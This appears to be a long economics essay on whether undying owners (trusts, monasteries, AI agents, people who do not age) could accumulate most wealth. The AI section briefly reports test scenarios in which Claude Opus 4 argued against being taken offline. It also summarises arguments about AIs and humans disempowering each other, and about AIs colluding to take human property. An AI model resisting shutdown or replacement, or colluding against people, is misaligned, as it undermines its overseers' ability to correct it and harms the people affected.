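In practice the rule allowed a trust to last about a century. Over that time, a fund that grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's wealth would grow about 20-fold relative to it. If the fund began with a millionth of the world's wealth, it would end with about 20 millionths.

Many places have since relaxed these limits. The Scottish Law Commission lists changes up to 2009:

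- Manitoba abolished its limits in 1983, Jersey in 2006 and Guernsey in 2007.
- South Australia did so in 1996, but its courts can order trustees to hand over property after 80 years.
- England and Wales adopted a single period of 125 years in 2009 and removed the limit on accumulation for most trusts.
- Several US states have abolished their limits, mainly so that residents can benefit from federal tax rules that favour perpetual trusts.

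Over 125 years, growing 3 percentage points a year faster multiplies a fund's relative size by about 43. Without a time limit, the law no longer stops the compounding.

It isn't clear how much these rules ever mattered. South Africa has never had a rule against perpetuities or a limit on accumulation, although it does restrict how many people in succession can have a life interest in the same property. The Commission says the country does not seem to have suffered from lacking these rules. That suggests other things usually stop trusts from growing very large.

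### A law that makes foundations less patient

Other laws control spending instead of duration. US foundations must generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, as Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

In the logarithmic case, a minimum payout of 5 per cent has about the same effect as a discount rate of 5 per cent, however patient the trustees are. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, a foundation that pays out 5 per cent needs a return of 7 per cent to keep its share of wealth, and 10 per cent to grow 3 percentage points a year faster than the economy.

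Trammell says foundations can largely get around the rule, and expects it to matter little if automation pushes returns far above 5 per cent. At more ordinary returns, the rule limits a foundation that obeys it to growing about as fast as the economy or slightly slower.

### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin died in April 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to help young men of good character enter a trade. The cities could spend part of the fund after 100 years and the rest after 200.

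Both funds lasted the full 200 years. When the term ended in 1990, Boston's was worth about $4.5 million (Woltman, 1990, *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*) and Philadelphia's about $2 million (Snopes, *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?*). Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, compares the combined $6.5 million with the $36 million that Franklin had forecast.

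The funds therefore reached less than a fifth of their target. Over two centuries, a shortfall in returns of only about 0.9 percentage points a year produces that gap. Bad loans, fees or a few decades of cautious investing could easily lower returns by that much without a noticeable crisis in any single year. Even the forecast $36 million would have been a tiny part of American wealth in 1990.

The purpose of Franklin's trusts changed more than their money did. Franklin had put Boston's selectmen, its elected officials, among those in charge of the city's fund. According to the City of Boston's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, a court appointed nine managers to replace them in 1904, and a special law incorporated the managers in 1908. Yenawine writes that courts also had to step in to stop abuses, and that the trusts failed to promote industry among the young as Franklin had hoped.

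In Philadelphia, part of the money helped create a science museum. The museum received another $850,000 after the second century and put it towards a building campaign that included an IMAX cinema, according to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*. Pennsylvania's legislature directed other money to community foundations around the state.

None of this broke Franklin's rules about the final payment, since the restrictions on its use ended after 200 years. A change of purpose doesn't necessarily reduce a fund, either. But whether a fund keeps saving depends on the people who run it, and Franklin's managers changed many times. If later trustees put the needs of their own time first, they act like heirs with a higher discount rate than the founder's.

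### Spending and ruin

Families without trustees have the same problem. Trammell thinks one important limit on family fortunes has been that somebody in the family periodically "splurged" them. Trusts that restrain impatient heirs are now easier to set up, but they give trustees and their advisers control over money that isn't theirs. That can be expensive, as it was for Thellusson's descendants.

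A company can last for centuries without accumulating wealth like a saver who never dies. Its managers usually can't keep its profits in the business forever, because the shareholders own the company and want some of the money. Even if the company did reinvest everything, the added wealth would belong to its shareholders, most of whom are people who retire and die, or funds that save for such people.

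Established companies also lose customers to newer ones. Trammell points out that much of each year's economic growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, largely by taking those customers. This competition can ruin an owner that has all its money in one business.

Spreading the money out avoids most of this danger. Suppose each business has a 2 per cent chance every year of becoming worthless. An owner with a single business will probably lose everything within 50 years, while one with small stakes in thousands of businesses loses about 2 per cent of its wealth every year. The average loss is the same, but the second owner bears it as a steady cost, which the return on its other businesses may more than cover. An owner that never dies and has small stakes in many businesses should therefore worry less about ruin than about seizure, which can take all its property in a country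 however many businesses it has invested in.

### How often undying owners fail

The annual rate of 4.5 per cent in Moll and colleagues' model is far too high for institutions like these. At that rate, a fund would have about a one in 8,000 chance of lasting 200 years, yet both of Franklin's funds did. At 1 per cent a year, each would have had a 14 per cent chance.

The monasteries allow a better estimate. Few new ones opened after 1300, yet 825 remained in 1535. If each had faced a 1 per cent yearly risk of closing, only about one in ten would have lasted those 235 years, which means more than 8,000 must have existed in 1300. That is unlikely, because the boom after the Norman Conquest produced only about 600 in a century. Before the king closed them all, the yearly risk to any one house was probably well below 1 per cent.

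English monasticism as a whole came close to disappearing twice in about a thousand years, first because of Viking raids and then under Henry VIII. That is a rate of roughly 0.2 per cent a year, though two events are too few to make the estimate reliable.

These owners are also unusually well documented. People tend to remember the funds that lasted, and many obscure ones may have disappeared with little record, so the typical risk could easily be higher.

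### The 460-year race

Suppose a fund owns one millionth of the world's wealth and outgrows the rest by 3 percentage points a year. To match the rest, it has to grow a million-fold relative to it, which takes

log(1,000,000)/0.03 ≈ 460 years.

If the fund faces a 1 per cent risk of total loss each year, its chance of lasting 460 years is e^(−4.6), or about 1 per cent.

The table shows how likely a fund is to last long enough to match the rest of the world's wealth if it starts with one millionth of that wealth. This chance depends on the risk divided by the lead, as the Pareto exponent did for savers who die at random.

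| Yearly lead over the rest | Years needed | Risk of loss 0.2% a year | Risk of loss 1% a year | Risk of loss 4.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,380 | 6% | One in a million | Practically zero |
| 3 points | 460 | 40% | 1% | One in a billion |
| 5 points | 280 | 58% | 6% | One in 250,000 |

For a fund with a lead of 3 points and a risk of 0.2 per cent, keeping that lead for 460 years is harder than surviving. Thellusson's trustees failed to increase the fund at all in 60 years, and the monasteries mostly spent what they earned. A very large fund would also shrink its own lead by pushing down the interest rate, r, an effect the table doesn't include.

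The fund does worse if its managers know about the risk, because a 1 per cent annual risk adds a percentage point to its effective discount rate, which cuts its lead from 3 points to 2. It then needs about 690 years, and its chance of lasting that long is about 0.1 per cent.

Partial losses do much less damage. A fund that loses half its wealth once a century still has an average lead of about 2.3 points, and it catches up with the rest after about 600 years instead of 460.

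### A hundred funds at once

The chance that at least one fund survives is much higher than 1 per cent if many try. Suppose a hundred funds each start with one millionth of the world's wealth, or a ten-thousandth in total. If their risks are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one lasts 460 years, and one survivor is enough to match everyone else's wealth.

This objection is right whenever the yearly risk is clearly lower than the lead. With a lead of 3 points and a risk of 1 per cent, the funds as a group gain on the rest by an average of 2 points a year, even though most of them eventually fail. The risk only raises the return that undying owners need to gain ground.

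Starting with more funds doesn't help once the yearly risk of failure is as high as the lead. At a risk of 3 per cent, which equals the lead, a single fund has a one in a million chance of lasting 460 years, so it would take a million funds to expect one survivor. But a million funds that each held a millionth of the world's wealth would already own all of it. At a risk of 4.5 per cent, the group's wealth grows 1.5 points a year more slowly than everyone else's, however many funds it starts with.

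The objection also assumes that the risks are independent, but the monasteries' risks were not. If the whole 1 per cent annual risk comes from laws or seizures that hit every fund together, the chance that at least one of a hundred funds lasts 460 years is 1 per cent, the same as for a single fund. If half the risk is shared and half is separate, that chance is about 10 per cent, which is the chance of avoiding a shared disaster for 460 years.

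Funds could reduce the shared risk by spreading their assets across countries, since Henry VIII could only take what was in his kingdom. But governments copy one another's laws. The Scottish Law Commission found that nearly all legal systems that recognise trusts have at some time limited how long a trust's terms can bind later generations.

A large number of funds may make such laws more likely. When Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, brought the Accumulations Bill to Parliament, one of his arguments was that several lawyers already had instructions to draw up wills like Thellusson's.

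## What remains of the limit for AI agents and people who do not age

Monasteries and trusts outlive people, but people run them, and people also seize, sue and overspend. AI systems might one day manage wealth without human trustees, and medicine might let some people live without ageing. The argument that owners like these would end up with nearly everything has six premises:

- The owners do not die.
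- Their aims survive when copies or new versions take over.
- They can own property, or direct whoever does.
- They keep saving.
- Newcomers bring no income of their own.
- Nothing seizes or wastes the wealth.

Much of the recent debate starts from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in December 2025. They argue that once machines can do all the work, wealth will belong to whoever is richest at that point and saves the most afterwards. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that, given their premises, this is "basic math". But he objects to their unstated premises, such as that humans will keep the capital and that everyone will respect property rights at any scale.

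### Models that last about a year

Software doesn't wear out, so an AI system could run for as long as somebody supplied computers and electricity, but developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the Claude models Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 each stayed in service for 12 to 14 months, counting from the date in the model's name. Eight versions of Opus came out between May 2025 and September 2026. A saver that lasts only 14 months, and whose wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, gains only about 3.5 per cent on them.

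Retirement doesn't destroy a model. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep every publicly released model's weights, the numbers that define it, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying customers. It doesn't promise to keep every model available, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, because each extra model in service adds to the cost. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT that February. The company had withdrawn the model once before and brought it back when some users asked for more time.

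An AI model in storage spends nothing, so a fortune that others invested for it could compound faster than one whose owner had living expenses. But that fortune would depend on trustees, as Thellusson's did.

AI models don't age, but they become obsolete, which lowers their earnings much as ageing lowers a person's. Suppose an AI agent could keep what it earned, and its earnings halved every year as better models arrived. In the perpetual-youth model with falling wages, people save if their discount rate is below the interest rate plus the rate at which their wages fall. With an interest rate of 2 per cent, this agent would save at any discount rate below about 71 per cent. That result assumes annuities. Without them, an agent that cared about nothing after its own retirement would probably spend its money before then.

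### Copies and successors

In the earlier example with random heirs, a patient 1 per cent of the population ended up with all the capital only if heirs copied their parents exactly. Unlike human parents, an AI system can be copied exactly, as many times as its owner will pay for.

Copies whose earnings go to an existing owner don't count as newcomers, and they don't spread risk very well. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank writes in a paper on legal personhood for AI (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026) that owners can create AI entities at almost no cost and divide their business among many of them, but if these run on the same model, one defect can cause harm in all of them at once. A hundred funds run by copies of one model would share much of their risk, as the monasteries did under Henry VIII.

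New versions inherit patience less reliably than copies do, because the developer decides how to train them. In the heirs example, the patient 1 per cent owned 94 per cent of the capital when families stayed patient for 500 years on average. If a new model took over every year, patience would have to carry over 99.8 per cent of the time to last that long on average.

There is some evidence that models favour successors like themselves. In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, especially if its replacement did not share its values. In an interview before its retirement, Opus 3 expressed hope that its "spark" would endure in later models. Anthropic records such preferences but doesn't commit to acting on them. However, what a model writes in a test or an interview is weak evidence of a lasting aim, and these statements were not about accumulating money.

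A founder could instead write the aim into the fund's rules. A trust deed might require the trustees to use whichever model is best at the time and to reinvest all the income. The models could then change every few months without affecting the plan. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit a person to one, which would help founders whose heirs or trustees might otherwise spend the money.

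Even without such rules, selection might favour saving. Suppose each yearly successor's discount rate moves up or down at random by 0.1 percentage points. After 100 years, a typical line of successors has moved about 1 point, enough to cancel a small initial lead in patience. This drift makes it hard for any one founder to control the distant future, but if there are many lines, the ones that happened to become more patient will still hold most of the money.

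### Holding the title

AI systems today do not own anything they earn. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that at least four American states explicitly prohibited AI personhood by November 2026. A Tennessee law of April 2026 excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's legal code, according to FastDemocracy.

Other proposals go further. A bill in the Ohio Legislature would stop AI systems from owning any property, assign their assets to the person responsible for them, and bar them from serving as company directors or managers. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, describes a similar bill that a Missouri senate committee heard in March. A Kentucky legislator proposed another ban on AI personhood in September, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky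 law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

Banning AI systems from owning property may not do much to prevent them from accumulating wealth. LegiPlex notes that Tennessee's definition of a person still includes corporations, so a company can own property that an AI system can't. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring an LLC-like company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. They oppose this and want the law to require human control. Even the Ohio bill, which would keep AI systems out of management, may not stop a human trustee from following an AI adviser's every recommendation.

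Who can take the money out matters more. One company can own another, as a lawyer explains in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, but a chain of companies must end somewhere. If it ends with human shareholders, they can demand dividends, and they will eventually retire and die. If it ends with a perpetual trust whose rules forbid spending, the wealth can compound as if the AI manager owned it.

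Some authors think AI systems should be able to own property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to argue that, under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by disempowering or destroying the other. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, both could gain more from trade. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs with property would have something to lose in a rebellion. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* adds that corporations already own property and respond to fines without being conscious. These arguments concern safety and liability, but a property right with no limit on accumulation would also give a patient AI agent the legal standing it now lacks to build wealth.

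### AIs or today's rich

Trammell and Patel expect the eventual owners to be people who are already rich, or their heirs and charities. They assume that AI systems will sell equally good investment advice to everyone with the same budget.

In a comment on their essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit argues that AIs will own the capital instead, and the human share will fall to roughly zero. Kulveit draws on an essay in which a writer called Beren says that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital that existing investors don't own. Investors could normally deal with this by buying a little of everything, but that doesn't work if AIs understand the new assets better than they do. Mowshowitz agrees that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs told to seek them.

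Even a small advantage of this kind would add up: if AIs earned 2 percentage points a year more than human investors and spent the same fraction of their wealth, their wealth would grow about sevenfold relative to the humans' in a century. But when an AI invests for a client, the client gets these gains. Kulveit's prediction can therefore come true only if AIs keep what they earn, and in late 2026 they have no legal way to do so in their own name.

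### Whether they would keep saving

In 2026, Trammell and Patel discussed the future of saving with Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Patel asked why a greedy industrialist wouldn't keep accumulating machines. Imas replied that the great industrialists of the past had ended up building libraries.

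Patel thought this was because they died. As they grew old, they handed their money to children who managed it badly, or to a trust. Trammell similarly said that a few people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but they haven't taken over the economy because of what he called dissipation shocks, in which their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

Imas mainly objected that people usually have enough at some point. They accumulate partly to win admiration, and then they spend the money. If many people have all the machines they want, the return on capital also falls, and the rich have less reason to invest. Imas accepted that this wouldn't apply to someone who valued accumulation for its own sake, and he had no answer to the suggestion that a few such people might be enough.

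Those exceptions matter because the interest rate, r, stays higher when most people stop saving, so anyone who keeps saving gains more. Such a saver is like a thrifty family in Ramsey's model that never reached bliss. Trammell mentioned several motives that might lead someone to keep saving, including competition for political or religious influence and a wish to create as many happy beings as possible.

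Falling returns may not discourage such a saver either. In one of Trammell's examples, a robot can turn into 100 robots in a year. If the price of robots falls by 99 per cent over the same year, an investor who wants to sell them and buy theatre tickets has gained nothing, but one who wants the robots themselves has 100 times as many.

A patient owner also has to take the right amount of risk. Suppose shares return 5 percentage points a year more than a safe asset on average, and a typical year is 20 points above or below that. Someone with fraction f of their wealth in shares then gains, in long-run growth over the safe asset, roughly

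f × 5% − f² × 2%.

Holding half of one's wealth in shares adds 2 percentage points a year to its growth. The best choice, which investors call the Kelly rule, is to borrow enough to hold 125 per cent in shares, and it adds about 3.1 points. At 250 per cent, losses in bad years cancel the whole gain. Trammell and Patel argue that if people save equally and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. A cautious owner can therefore end up poorer than a less patient one who invests closer to the rule.

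Patel suggested another reason why the heirs of someone like Rockefeller don't own everything. Before index funds, it was very hard to own a slice of the whole economy, and a small fraction of the economy of a century ago produced most of the value that exists now. An heir who missed those businesses fell behind even without spending much. Today's investors can avoid this more easily, although Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

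Present AI systems have no money to save, so there is no evidence on how much they would spend. An AI agent wouldn't need food or a pension, but it might need a lot of computing power. Buying computers would count as saving if they produced income, and as spending otherwise.

### When wages stop mattering

Until now, young people have built up wealth mainly by saving part of their wages, and the capital they buy has raised the wages of the next generation. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would stop new generations from catching up this way. If robots could do everything workers do, more capital would no longer raise wages by making labour scarce. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones for the same reason.

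Under what Trammell and Patel call "full automation", people might be very well paid by today's standards and still earn only a tiny share of total income. A child's eventual wealth would then depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it the parents passed on. Anyone who spent the family fortune could never earn it back.

A person's wealth would depend heavily on when they entered the economy. Suppose r stays at 30 per cent, however much capital there is, and wages grow by 2 per cent a year. Two people each invest a year's pay when they start work, ten years apart, and each fund pays out 1 per cent a year. When the second person invests, the first person's fund is about 15 times larger than the second's. With a discount rate of 1 per cent and a birth rate of 2 per cent, the earlier bound would cap r at 5 per cent. At 30 per cent, the economy cannot reach a steady state,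 because existing fortunes outgrow anything that newcomers bring.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, calls an economy in which wages' share of income falls to zero a "knife-edge". It could happen if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task. Otherwise, capital would have to grow without limit, which requires a return that always covers depreciation and rewards savers for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, new capital must always yield at least 33 per cent before depreciation. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could instead level off at 70 or 80 per cent.

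That would be reassuring for wages but much less so for ownership. In the two-period formula, if capital receives 70 per cent of income and an agent that never dies discounts the future at 1 per cent, mortals who save 23 per cent of their wages own about 13 per cent of the capital. If they save 43 per cent instead, they own about 25 per cent. If capital receives 95 per cent of income, these ownership shares fall to about 2 and 3 per cent. So newcomers could lose most of their influence on who owns capital long before wages disappeared.

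Imas thinks wages may survive because people value human involvement for its own sake. In one experiment, people bidding real money for a unique art print offered much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids fell a lot for the human-made print but not for the AI-made one. Many jobs could keep a human part of this kind, such as explaining a diagnosis to a patient after machines have done the rest of the doctor's work.

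Trammell expects new machine-made goods to absorb most spending instead. A medieval Mongolian who foresaw automation might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. But people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

For now, wages make up about 60 per cent of income, according to Patel, and Imas notes that employment among Americans of prime working age is close to its record high. Neither fact is much evidence about an economy with far more capable machines, but today's newcomers still earn the wages that have limited the wealth of patient savers in the past.

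A government could also give newcomers an income. The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a hypothetical basic income of $50,000 a year. This would have the same effect as a wage in the bound on r, provided it grew as fast as the economy. If it stayed at $50,000 while capital multiplied, newcomers' share of wealth would still shrink towards zero.

### Taxes, seizure and waste

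Trammell and Patel think the shocks that have broken up fortunes could become rarer. Families would have more reason to protect their money, and AI might help rulers keep the world stable enough for property to last.

When a shock did occur, it would no longer help newcomers in the same way. Workers can use their wages to buy some of what a ruined family sells, but in an economy without wages the buyers would be other owners of capital. If a hundred undying owners hold everything and one goes bankrupt, the other 99 own slightly more. Anyone else would benefit only if the state took the wealth and distributed it.

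Very high returns wouldn't speed up the competition among these owners. If they all earn 30 per cent, the wealth of an owner that spends 1 per cent of it a year grows 3 percentage points faster than that of an owner that spends 4 per cent, just as it would at lower returns. Starting with a millionth of the world's wealth, the owner that spends less would still need about 460 years to match the rest, whereas people who own nothing would fall behind immediately.

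Mowshowitz doubts that property rights would last that long, and considers it "rather unwise" to expect them to survive the arrival of superintelligence. Assadi argues that expropriation is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next. But AIs might agree to protect one another's property and take only human property. Mowshowitz points out that powerful groups have often taken property from groups without power in this way.

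A tax is a milder way to limit large fortunes. If a government taxes all wealth at 3 per cent a year and shares the revenue equally, people in the logarithmic case still spend the same fraction of their wealth. A very rich owner whose wealth would otherwise have grown 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's therefore no longer gains on them. Trammell and Patel favour a worldwide capital tax whose rate rises with wealth. They also suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, like the one for American foundations.

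Albrecht objects that a capital tax would lower wages, as it does in Stiglitz's model, for as long as wages mattered. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, and expect it to be hard to enforce. An investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could escape a tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. The second country would have twice as much of the capital as the first after around a decade at a return of 5 per cent, or after a year at 100 per cent.

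Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic about taxes. It suggests that voters who tolerate rich people today might feel differently about unemployed billionaires who would dominate them forever. That seems plausible as long as voters still control the government. It also fits the history of mortmain and the Thellusson will, when Parliament and the Crown acted against undying owners long before those owners had most of the wealth.

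### People who do not age

People with greatly extended lives have several things that AI agents lack. They can legally own property, they need no copies or successors, and their aims can last as long as they do.

People who do not age could still die in accidents. If accidents killed one person in a thousand each year and births were just as rare, patient people in the two-type example would hold wealth worth 98 years' pay on average, compared with 25 when lives average 50 years.

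Longer lives raise ordinary people's share of the capital if people still grow old, because they save more for a longer retirement. People who never age can keep working and may hardly need to save, so a treatment that abolished old age would concentrate ownership among patient savers.

Several things that now break up fortunes would also disappear. Patel's ageing industrialists gave their money away because they were running out of time. A founder with four children now leaves each a quarter of the fortune, and each grandchild may get a sixteenth. A founder who doesn't die doesn't have to divide it. Trammell and Patel recommend high taxes on large inheritances, but Mowshowitz thinks these would raise nothing because the ultra-rich wouldn't die. Imas agreed that living forever would change his account a good deal.

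New arrivals would still limit how far the old could get ahead. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a hypothetical world 1,000 years from now with 8 billion people alive today and 92 billion born later, all receiving a basic income. The older group would have had up to 1,000 years to invest and, according to the post, would be "as gods" compared with the young.

How much of the limit remains depends on whether the basic income keeps up with the economy. Growth from 8 billion to 100 billion people over 1,000 years is about 0.25 per cent a year. If nobody dies, this is also the birth rate, b. In a steady state with logarithmic utility, the total wealth of even the most patient people, including the value of future payments, can grow faster than newcomers' starting wealth by at most b a year. After 1,000 years, the oldest people would have no more than about 12 times the total wealth of a newcomer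 with the same income. They could be millions of times richer only if capital kept growing faster than the basic income.

It is also unclear whether anyone could stay equally patient for 1,000 years. If a person's patience changed at random every 50 years or so, their fortune would behave like that of a family whose heirs differ in patience. In this respect, people who do not age may be less suited to endless saving than a trust with fixed rules.

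### Taking away death, ageing and wages

The two-period example can show how much of the limit depends on each. The table assumes that everyone except one very patient owner discounts the future at 4 per cent a year. They save 23 per cent of their wages for old age, and capital receives a third of income, except in rows that give different values.

| What changes | Capital owned by everyone else |
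|---|---|
| Nothing: the patient owner dies too and leaves no heir | Practically 100% |
| The patient owner stops dying | 62% |
| The owner stops dying, and nobody else ages or retires | 0%, but they keep their wages |
| The owner stops dying, others still retire, and wages fall to 1% of income | 0.3% |

Death limits how long one owner's wealth can compound. Even if that owner never dies, other people still own most of the capital in this example, because they grow old and have to save. If they stop ageing, they lose that reason to save, but new arrivals still have wages to live on. If wages shrink to almost nothing, people may want to save as much as before but have very little to save from.

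Longer human lives don't by themselves reduce wages, but AI agents that could replace workers would, whether or not the agents owned anything. The gains would go first to the agents' owners.
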